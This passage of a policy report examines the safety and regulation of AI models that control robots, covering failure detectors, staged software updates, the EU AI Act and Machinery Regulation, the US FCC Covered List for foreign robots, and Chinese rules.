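The draft standard ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill a gap in safety requirements for humanoids and other robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power" (ISO, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*). According to a proposal for the standard, posted by the British manufacturing association MTA, ISO 10218 did not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless trucks excluded balancing robots. The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover humanoids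 in parks and shops. A second part, on installing these robots for particular jobs, has not yet been written.

### Precedents from medical devices and cars

Makers of medical devices often use software that wasn't written for medical use, such as an operating system inside an infusion pump. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls this "software of unknown provenance". The term also covers older software without adequate development records. Depending on how much harm the software could cause, the device maker has to specify what it needs the component to do, record the exact version, check published lists of known faults, and separate the component from critical functions.

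When the device maker classifies the danger, it must assume that the software will fail, and can then take account of safeguards outside the software. A robot maker could treat downloaded weights the same way, by assuming that the model will eventually command the worst movement the motors can make and then checking whether the safety controller would prevent an injury. The list of known faults would be harder to obtain, because the documentation for robot models usually gives success rates without listing dangerous scenes.

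Carmakers have a method that requires more from the supplier. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, allows a company to develop a "safety element out of context", meaning a component designed before the company knows which car it will go into. The company writes down what it assumes about the car and designs the component accordingly. A chip maker might assume, for example, that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it freezes. The carmaker then checks every assumption. If one is wrong, somebody has to change the car or the component, or show that the difference does not affect safety.

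A robot model supplier that followed this method would have to state at least the following.

| Subject | What the supplier might state | What the robot maker would check |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Positions, image quality and the largest acceptable mounting error | Calibration of each robot |
| Timing | The longest delay the model can handle, such as 240 milliseconds | The slowest connection at the site |
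| Movement | Permitted speeds, loads and motor settings | Settings in its own controller |
| People | Whether anyone may be within reach, and which separate safeguards are necessary | Scanners, force limits and fences |
| Interruptions | What the model does when it restarts after a stop | That the robot does not repeat the movement that caused the stop |
| Fine-tuning | Which changes are acceptable and which tests to repeat afterwards | Results from the fine-tuned version |
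| Origin | Exact version, base models and how long the version will remain available | A record of what each robot runs |

A supplier could simplify its task by assuming that nobody will ever be within the robot's reach. That would be accurate for a fenced factory cell, but in a kitchen it would leave the robot maker to do nearly all the work of keeping people safe. NVIDIA promises even less in its licences.

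ISO 26262, a car safety standard, deals mainly with malfunctions. Another car standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise without a malfunction. Engineers using it look for situations that a system handles badly. A robot model would need both kinds of analysis, because a model that mistakes a glove for a pan handle may be working exactly as its supplier built it.

### Detecting failures during operation

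A safety controller cannot detect that the robot has picked up the wrong packet, but a failure detector of the kind described earlier might. Developers usually set the detector's alarm threshold using successful attempts. A lower threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more jobs that would have succeeded.

The best recent results are useful but fall well short of what a safety function needs. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector on GR00T N1.7's internal activity in simulated household tasks. The table gives the detector's results at a target of 20% false alarms, along with results from two other studies.

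| Study and setting | Failures caught | False alarms in successful attempts | Timing of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podolinsky and colleagues, familiar tasks | 73% | 19% | By the time the failure became apparent |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, new tasks | 62% | 37% | By the time the failure became apparent |
| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, real robot at a stove | 8 of 11 | 1 of 8 | Median of two seconds before the operator stopped the robot |
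| *VLA-FAIL*, six real-robot tasks with two models | 33% to 100% | 0% to 33% | At any time before the attempt ended |

On new tasks, false alarms reached nearly twice the target. Podolinsky and colleagues also tried a stricter method of setting the threshold that had to limit both false alarms and missed failures. It produced no threshold in 7 of 14 runs. In the others, the detector caught 37% of failures on new tasks, with 16% false alarms. Getting no threshold is inconvenient, but the robot maker at least has a warning before the robot starts work.

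A two-second warning gives a controller enough time to stop an arm, but probably doesn't give a remote operator enough time to understand the scene. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* reports that operators typically stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it started to go wrong. Many alarms raised two seconds before the stop may therefore have come just as the failure began. *FailureSpot* reports that, at its most accurate setting, alarms came before the average start of failure. The monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) detects failures only as they occur.

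Some apparent early warnings of robot failure may result from how researchers run the tests. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced a published detector with a timer that raised an alarm after a set time, whatever the robot was doing. The timer matched or beat the detector on four of five tasks. On one of those four, it scored 97% and the detector scored 71%, where the score is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Successful attempts ended as soon as the robot finished, while failed ones usually ran until time was up, so a long attempt was probably a failure. The detector did better on a measure that rewards early alarms. Li and colleagues conclude that the benefit of early warning remains "unestablished". Podolinsky and colleagues reduce this problem by ignoring late alarms, although they relied on an AI model to mark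 when each failure began.

An accurate alarm can also come too late to save the job. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, returned a simulator to saved moments in failed attempts and tried different responses. Of 66 failed attempts by one version of OpenVLA, only 14 contained a moment from which carrying on had at least an even chance of success, by a cautious estimate. This rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which it paused, sometimes put down what it held, and drew back. When the only response was to stop and start again, even a detector that caught every failure would waste more time than it saved if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts.

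Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted only time and resets, but a rough calculation that includes injuries gives a similar answer. The fleet of 10,000 robots has one accident per 100,000 robot-days. At $50,000 per accident, that is 50 cents per robot per day, so a detector that prevented 70% of accidents would save 35 cents. If each robot does 200 jobs a day and a false alarm costs 10 cents in lost work, the detector saves money only if fewer than 1.75% of jobs trigger false alarms. If 20% did, the false alarms would cost $4 per robot per day. Slowing the arm for a few seconds after an alarm would cost much less than stopping it, so today's detectors look better suited to slowing robots than to stopping them.

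How the model is supplied also determines who can run a failure detector. With hosted inference, a customer could normally run only the half of *VLA-FAIL* that compares successive plans. Alone, that half caught between 17% and 100% of failures, depending on the task and the model. It can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instructions, such as one that smoothly delivers the wrong medicine. *VLA-FAIL* warns that safety around people cannot depend on its predictions alone. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out, so it would fit most naturally in front of a safety controller.

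### Releasing an update to 100 robots first

A supplier can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few robots first. Suppose a new version makes 1% of robots fail dangerously soon after installation. If the supplier updates all 10,000 robots at once, about 100 will fail. If it starts with 100 robots, it should expect one failure, and the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

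The first 100 robots still have a 37% chance of all working normally. If they do, and the supplier then updates all the others, about 99 of those will fail. On average, the whole release therefore causes about 37 failures. Adding an intermediate stage of 1,000 robots lowers that average to about 4, because a fault this common would almost certainly appear among the 900 robots added.

These figures assume that someone notices and reports every failure. If operators report only half of them, the chance of a warning from the first 100 robots falls to 39%. The fault also has to appear during the trial. A trigger that occurs on 1 day in 1,000 has only a 0.7% chance of occurring during a week-long trial.

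Choosing carefully which robots get the update first can help more than adding robots to the trial at random. If the update breaks only one type of robot, and that type makes up 1% of the fleet, 100 robots chosen at random would have about a 64% chance of including one. A supplier that includes every type in the trial is certain to include one. The supplier should also start at sites where few people come within the robots' reach, since the people near the first robots bear most of the risk.

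With open weights, nobody controls the order in which robot makers install a new version. They may install it on different dates, which spreads the risk, but the first maker to see a failure has no obvious way to warn the others.

The main drawback of staged updates is delay, which matters most for security repairs. Suppose the two stages take five days and 1 update in 20 has a fault like the one above. Staging then prevents about five failures per update on average. If the same update also closes a security hole, and attackers take over more than one unprotected robot a day with equally serious results, staging causes more harm than it prevents. A supplier can often avoid this choice by sending security repairs, such as one for Unitree's Bluetooth flaw, separately from new weights.

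### Old versions, local fallback and a second model

A robot maker can also keep a fixed version of the model for a while. Its test results then remain valid, and it can return to that version if a newer one fails. However, known faults remain unfixed, and a supplier that hosts the model has to keep old versions running for customers who have not upgraded. Ingold suggests borrowing an arrangement from American medical device regulation, in which a manufacturer gets approval in advance for specified kinds of change. That would suit routine retraining better than a new base model.

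A robot with hosted inference also needs a local fallback, which is software on the robot that takes over when the connection fails. If the robot is cooking, a short program that puts down the pan, draws back the arm and switches off the gripper may be enough, but it must work from whatever position the robot is in when the connection drops. A smaller open model such as π0.5 could handle more situations, but it would need an on-board computer and a second set of tests. The robot maker should occasionally disconnect the robot on purpose, because a fallback that nobody has used for a year may no longer work. If many robots enter the same fallback together, they may block one another, as Baidu's robotaxis blocked roads in Wuhan.

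A second model, preferably with a different backbone, can replace the first during an outage or check its proposals, but running two large models nearly doubles the computing required. Disagreement between the models is also a poor sign of danger, since one may reach round the left side of a pan and the other round the right, both safely. A small detector trained only to recognise hands near the gripper would need less computing and be easier to test. It could send the safety controller an additional stop signal, but should never be able to overrule the scanner.

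## What governments require of models and robots from abroad

Liability law mostly applies after an accident, but governments also set conditions that a company must meet before it sells a robot. The European Union bases its requirements mainly on what a product does, so a robot from Shenzhen has to meet the same ones as a robot from Stuttgart. Since July 2026 the United States has also restricted mobile robots by their place of manufacture. Neither approach necessarily covers a foreign model. The EU's duties for AI models may not apply to one that only produces movements, and the American restriction does not depend on who trained the robot's model.

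### Does the AI Act cover a model that only moves robots?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on suppliers of "general-purpose AI models". It defines these as models that show significant generality, can do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different systems. A model that runs a kitchen arm, a wheel loader and a humanoid seems to fit this definition.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. Engineers estimate the number of operations with a rule of thumb:

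operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (small pieces of data) that the model processed in training. The backbone of Physical Intelligence's π0.7 started as a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, which Google trained on about 4 trillion tokens. That gives 9.6 × 10²², just under the threshold, and the later training on robot data may have taken the total over it. The language model inside Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B has about 1.7 billion parameters and processed about 36 trillion tokens, which gives 3.7 × 10²³.

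A model that outputs only movements fails the second half of the test, however much training it had. The Commission emphasises language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and so can do more kinds of task. It gives game-playing and weather-prediction models as examples of heavily trained models that are still too narrow.

This does not settle the question, because the guidelines are not binding and a model that fails their test could still meet the definition if it is unusually general. A supplier that advertises one model for every robot would find it awkward to argue that the model is narrow. For now, the definition probably excludes a model that only controls movement, and probably includes one that also plans its work in written sentences.

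In the apple-moving robot described earlier, Qwen3-VL, at the start of the chain, probably counts as general-purpose because it writes text and exceeds the threshold. Oddly, GR00T N1.7, which produces the robot's movements, probably does not.

### Duties of suppliers and of companies that change a model

The supplier of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office and explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Suppliers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

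A supplier outside the EU must first appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the documentation and deals with the AI Office. The representative has to resign if it has reason to think the supplier is breaking the rules.

Much of this does not apply to open models. If a supplier publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free licence, it needs neither the documentation nor a representative, though it still needs the copyright policy and the data summary. A European company that builds a robot on a model derived from Qwen3-VL can therefore read what kinds of data Alibaba used, but the Act does not entitle it to learn how well the model recognises hands.

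Suppliers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A robot model with 5 billion parameters would have to be trained on about 330 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, far more than any robot company is known to have used.

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes a supplier only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If it cannot find out or estimate that figure, the limit is normally a third of 10²³ operations. If the Stuttgart company fine-tunes a model with 3 billion parameters on a billion tokens of its own recordings, it uses about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of that limit.

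A robot maker can also take on the supplier's duties if it builds a foreign model into a product for the EU market even though the model's supplier has clearly excluded the EU in its terms. The guidelines then treat the robot maker as the model's supplier, so it would owe documentation for a model it did not train.

The Act's stricter rules for "high-risk" systems were due to apply to AI in products such as machinery from August 2027. In May 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. They also agreed to regulate machinery mainly under its own safety law, which lets the Commission add requirements for AI.

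### The Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act

That safety law is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It would cover the Stuttgart company's robot in a restaurant. The regulation excludes many household appliances, so the home version may fall under the EU's rules for electrical and radio equipment instead.

The manufacturer must assess the dangers of its machine, including those from behaviour that develops after the sale. A machine that learns must not act outside its defined task and movement space, a limit that a safety controller like the one described earlier could enforce. If software performs a safety function, the machine must keep a record of the software's safety decisions for a year and a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. An investigator might learn from these records why the controller failed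 to stop an arm, but might not learn which version of the model moved it, since the model is not obviously safety software.

For most robots, the manufacturer can declare on its own that it has met the requirements. But an independent body must examine any machine-learning system that has "self-evolving behaviour" and ensures a safety function. If a foreign model moves a robot's arm and a conventional controller stops it, only the controller ensures safety, and the controller does not learn. Engineers recommend this arrangement, and it also exempts the model from compulsory outside examination. The exemption is reasonable for injuries that a force limit can prevent, such as crushed hands, because the controller is much easier to check than the model, but it is less reasonable for harm that no force limit prevents. Lawyers disagree about whether a model counts as self-evolving if its parameters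 stay fixed after training.

The importer of a foreign robot must check that the manufacturer has done the assessment and prepared the documents. Someone established in the EU must also be available to the authorities. Nobody has an equivalent role for an open-weight model that the manufacturer downloaded.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected products. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to check components from other companies, keep a list of software components, and provide security updates for at least five years unless the product has a shorter expected life. The reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that somebody is actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. Unitree would have to meet those deadlines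 if an attacker used a flaw like its Bluetooth weakness on robots in Europe today, but not if researchers had only demonstrated the flaw.

This law will help more with planted faults than with accidental errors. A model that mistakes a glove for a pan handle is unsafe even if nobody has broken into it. It is also unclear whether the law covers hosted models. It covers remote computing that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for, and a robot maker could argue that it neither designed nor is responsible for an American supplier's general-purpose API.

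### The American list of foreign-made robots

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to authorise most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them. It also keeps the Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk and that cannot get a new authorisation. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices", a day after a group of agencies convened by the White House sent it a finding of unacceptable risk. According to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026), the commission cannot change the list on its own initiative and must carry out such findings.

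By the definition that the law firm Steptoe sets out, an advanced robotic device must be able to move on the ground, operate at a distance from a person, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) together with any docking station. It must also contain a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote command. The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, and includes "AI or machine-learning model weights". The definition excludes cars, drones, medical devices and fixed industrial arms, among other machines.

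The rule uses a model's weights only to help decide whether a machine is an advanced robot, so running a foreign model does not make a robot foreign. Under a test from American procurement law, a robot counts as foreign unless the manufacturer makes it in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* concludes that coverage "turns entirely on hardware provenance".

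The threshold rises to 75% in 2029 under the procurement regulation, as both Sidley and Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) report. K&L Gates instead gives 70%, citing the FCC's FAQ.

Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that procurement law waives the component test for commercial off-the-shelf products, so a company might be able to assemble a robot in the United States entirely from foreign parts. The other law firms describe the test without mentioning this waiver. The waiver may help few new robots, because an off-the-shelf product must already sell in substantial quantities, and a new model cannot be sold until the FCC authorises it.

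### An Ohio robot and a Hangzhou robot

Suppose a company in Ohio builds a wheeled warehouse robot from $20,000 of components, $13,400 of them American. The company downloads a free Chinese open-weight model and fine-tunes it on its own recordings. American components make up 67% of the cost, so the robot is not on the Covered List. Even if the model counted as a component, it would add nothing to the foreign share of the cost because it was free. The company needs an ordinary FCC authorisation, which doesn't require anyone to ask who trained the model.

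In 2029 a new version of the same robot would need more than $15,000 of American components, so with $13,400 it would count as foreign. Switching to an American AI model would not change that, but replacing a little over $1,600 of foreign motors or batteries with American ones would.

If a company in Hangzhou builds a humanoid and an American supplier's model in California controls its every movement, the humanoid is still on the list and cannot get a new authorisation without special approval. The same would be true if a German company built the robot in Stuttgart or an American company built it in Mexico. Parts from allied countries also count as foreign, according to Sidley.

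The restriction would not apply to a foreign-built kitchen arm fixed to a counter, because the arm does not move around. The same arm on a mobile base would be covered, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* explains. Both versions could run the same AI model and pose the same danger to a person's hand.

### Approvals, updates and changes since August

The maker of a foreign robot has until 1 January 2028 to apply for a "conditional approval", which only the Department of War can grant. According to Steptoe, the maker must disclose, among other things, every owner of 5% or more, the nationality of its directors, a full list of parts, the software's country of origin, and who is responsible for updates. This is the only step in the American process that requires a company to disclose where its software came from, and it would apply to the Hangzhou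 company but not to the Ohio company.

The applicant must also present a plan for manufacturing in the United States. Sidley reports that the plan must state how many people the company will hire, how many square feet of factory space it will add and how much it will invest. A company that breaks the terms loses the approval and can never apply again. Morrison Foerster thinks a company whose supply chain relies heavily on China is highly unlikely to succeed, whatever it promises.

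The FCC granted its first conditional approvals for foreign-produced robots on 9 September, for four robot lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026). This shows that a foreign company can obtain approval, although these mowers are a much easier case than a humanoid from China.

Robots that the FCC had authorised before 28 July can stay on sale, and owners can keep using them. An earlier rule bars changes to equipment on the list, which would have stopped the robots' makers from updating their software. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) waives that rule until at least 1 January 2029 for software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". These include all updates that keep a device working, such as security repairs.

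Retraining a model so that the robot stops gripping gloved hands should qualify, since it reduces harm. It is less clear whether a maker could install a new base model that lets an old robot do new jobs. The problem may not arise with hosted inference, because the supplier changes the model on its own servers and the authorised device stays the same.

Several things have changed since August:

- On 20 August the FCC updated its guidance to say that automated guided vehicles, which carry loads along set paths in warehouses, may be covered. The definition of a robot stayed the same, as Crowell & Moring point out.
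- On 13 October a separate restriction took effect on devices with certain chips from companies named on the list. *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the FCC has already used it against two products with chips from a Huawei subsidiary. The restriction concerns hardware, so a Chinese model does not trigger it.
- On 22 October the FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver to avoid disrupting its chip production, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). Intel had feared that its robots would not receive equipment updates, as Hess (2026), in *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*, reports.

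*Covered List Roundup* describes one waiver, apparently the Intel waiver, as the first to allow hardware changes to an already authorised robot.

Other changes are still proposals. K&L Gates reports that the FCC wants companies to disclose lists of their hardware and software components, which could reveal a model's origin if the final rule counts model weights as software. The FCC also proposes to let a company import only 40 foreign robots for research, down from 4,000. The lower limit could hamper American model suppliers, which often develop and test their models on Chinese robots.

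Existing authorisations may not be permanent. In June the FCC barred imports of previously authorised equipment that it had added to its Covered List in 2024 or earlier, according to BACL's *Recent 2026 Covered List Changes*. Pillsbury describes a proposal to do the same to some "military-grade" drones. Neither step affects robots, but a robot maker planning ten years of sales should allow for the possibility that the FCC will restrict them in the same way.

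### Rules about who controls the software

The United States already restricts some foreign software in cars. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a connected-vehicle rule that bars certain software and hardware from companies linked to China or Russia. The software restrictions cover automated driving and external communications, and start with model year 2027. Restrictions on connectivity hardware start with model year 2030. Sidley contrasts this rule with the robot listing, which took effect immediately and applies regardless of the maker's nationality.

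A similar rule for robots would treat the two examples very differently.

| Rule | Ohio robot with a Chinese open-weight model | Hangzhou humanoid with an American hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Covered List | Not covered if it passes the component test | Covered; needs a conditional approval |
| A connected-vehicle rule extended to robots | Barred, unless an exception for open-source software applies | The American model would be acceptable; the Chinese company's own software would not |
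| EU product rules | Same duties as any other robot | Same duties, with an importer to check them |

The exception for open-source software could decide the Ohio company's case. The vehicle rule exempts software whose complete source code is public, unless a company has modified it for its own use without sharing the result. The Ohio company did this when it fine-tuned the model privately. Even an unmodified model might not qualify if its developer released the weights without the training code and data.

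A hidden base model, such as the Alibaba model that GR00T N1.7 is built on, would be even harder to classify. A regulator would have to decide how much Chinese training makes a model Chinese, and would then need a way to trace which earlier models it was built from.

As of early December 2026, the United States appears to have no general ban on using Chinese open-weight models. AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots. Here’s why* (2026) reported in July that the government was considering controls. Existing restrictions mostly apply to public bodies, many of which forbid their staff to use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For now, a private American robot maker can build on a Chinese model such as Qwen.

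A ban would also be hard to enforce against open weights. The government could forbid companies to sell robots that contain them, but it could not remove copies already on thousands of computers. A ban could also leave fewer base models in use, so more robots would share each one.

### China's rules for embodied AI

China appears to have no national law specifically on embodied AI, the usual Chinese term for AI that controls a physical body. In early 2026, its industry ministry published a framework for standards on humanoids and embodied AI, covering parts, whole robots, applications, and safety and ethics. The framework is mainly a plan for standards that committees still have to write. Since May 2025, Hangzhou, where Unitree is based, has had its own regulation, whose main purpose is to promote the industry.

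More general laws already affect foreign models. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and training data, and some must register their models and pass a security assessment. The authorities can block a foreign service that does not comply. The rules cover services that generate "text, images, audio, video and other content", but it is unclear whether a robot's movement counts as content, as it is with the equivalent question in Europe.

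China's data laws are probably a bigger obstacle for an American supplier that hosts its model. A robot in a Shanghai flat would send pictures of the residents to California many times a minute. A company that sends sensitive information on at least 10,000 people abroad in a year needs a government security assessment. If it sends information on fewer people, it generally needs a standard contract or a certificate. Pictures from factories may also need an assessment if the authorities class them as "important data".

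None of this prevents a Chinese company from downloading GR00T, because the pictures then stay on the robot. In practice, China's rules discourage hosted foreign models much more than open ones. This makes some sense for protecting privacy and limiting outside control, but not for guarding against faults already in the weights.

### Does origin matter for safety?

The American agencies give two reasons for their restriction, security and supply. A networked robot collects pictures, sound and maps, and a hostile government might obtain these or "remotely commandeer the robots". K&L Gates notes that the agencies relied partly on actual incidents, such as the flaws in Unitree's robots and DJI's vacuums. China also makes roughly 85% of the world's humanoids, according to AP, so it could cut off deliveries in a crisis.

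Another argument for rules based on origin is that nobody can certify that a model from an untrusted supplier is free of planted faults. It may therefore be sensible to ask who made the model and which government could put pressure on them. This is probably the best argument for such rules, but it applies most directly to the model, and the Covered List does not take the model's origin into account.

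The origin of the hardware still matters. If an American model runs a Chinese humanoid, the Chinese company normally writes the low-level software for the motors, cameras and network connection. Unitree's Bluetooth flaw was in that software, and using a trustworthy model would not have fixed it.

Beijing quickly accused the United States of protectionism, according to an AP story carried by ABC15 Arizona. The details of the restriction give the accusation some support. It covers robots from Germany and Japan, and applicants for approval have to promise American jobs and factory space, neither of which makes a robot harder to hack. According to the FCC's fact sheet, the listing also does not affect purchases by the federal government, even though the government has more sensitive information to protect than households do. Congress may address part of that gap. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid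 robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill to stop the military from using Chinese robots.

The American government could reply that factories are a security matter, because a country that makes no robots depends on those that do. That is a serious argument about supply, but it has no bearing on whether a particular robot is safe to stand beside.

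The country a robot or its software comes from is a poor predictor of ordinary accidents. Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut, although the company and its software were American. Steptoe's list of what an applicant must disclose doesn't include injury records or tests with people nearby, so the Department of War could approve a robot without learning how often it hits someone.

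The European approach has the opposite weakness. It addresses whether a robot is safe, but it relies mostly on the manufacturer's own assessment, which can only be partial if the company cannot inspect its model. The EU is also moving some way towards origin rules. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict components from high-risk foreign suppliers in critical sectors such as energy and transport.

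### What a regulator can inspect, recall or stop

The powers differ most once a dangerous robot is already in use.

| Rule | What the authorities can inspect | What they can stop or recall | Main gap for a shared robot model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The supplier's documents, and the model itself through an API or its source code | The Commission can order the supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Probably does not cover models that only produce movements |
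| EU Machinery Regulation | The robot's technical file, safety logs and, if justified, the source code of its safety software | National authorities can order repairs, a sales ban or a recall | Applies to each type of robot separately |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security assessments and component lists | Similar powers, for security risks | Does not cover honest mistakes by the model |
| US Covered List | Evidence of where the robot and its parts come from; more for a conditional approval | Imports and sales of new models without authorisation | Leaves existing robots in use and ignores who trained the model |
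| US connected-vehicle rule | Companies' declarations and supply-chain records | Sales of vehicles with prohibited software or hardware | Does not apply to robots |

To enforce the ban on sales, the FCC can fine companies that sell unauthorised robots and have the robots seized. Deliberate violations can also lead to prosecution, according to Morrison Foerster. If an authorised robot starts injuring people, other agencies have to act. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, can order a recall of a dangerous household robot from any country.

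Suppose Belgian inspectors conclude that a fault in the Korean supplier's new base model caused the crushed hand at the parcel depot near Liège. They can order the Belgian company to repair or withdraw its robot, and EU procedures will alert the other member states. But four other companies use the same base model, and no public register lists them. If the model doesn't meet the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, the Commission cannot use the Act's powers over such models to make the supplier name its customers or restore the old version. The inspectors would have to ask the supplier or find the other robots one by one.
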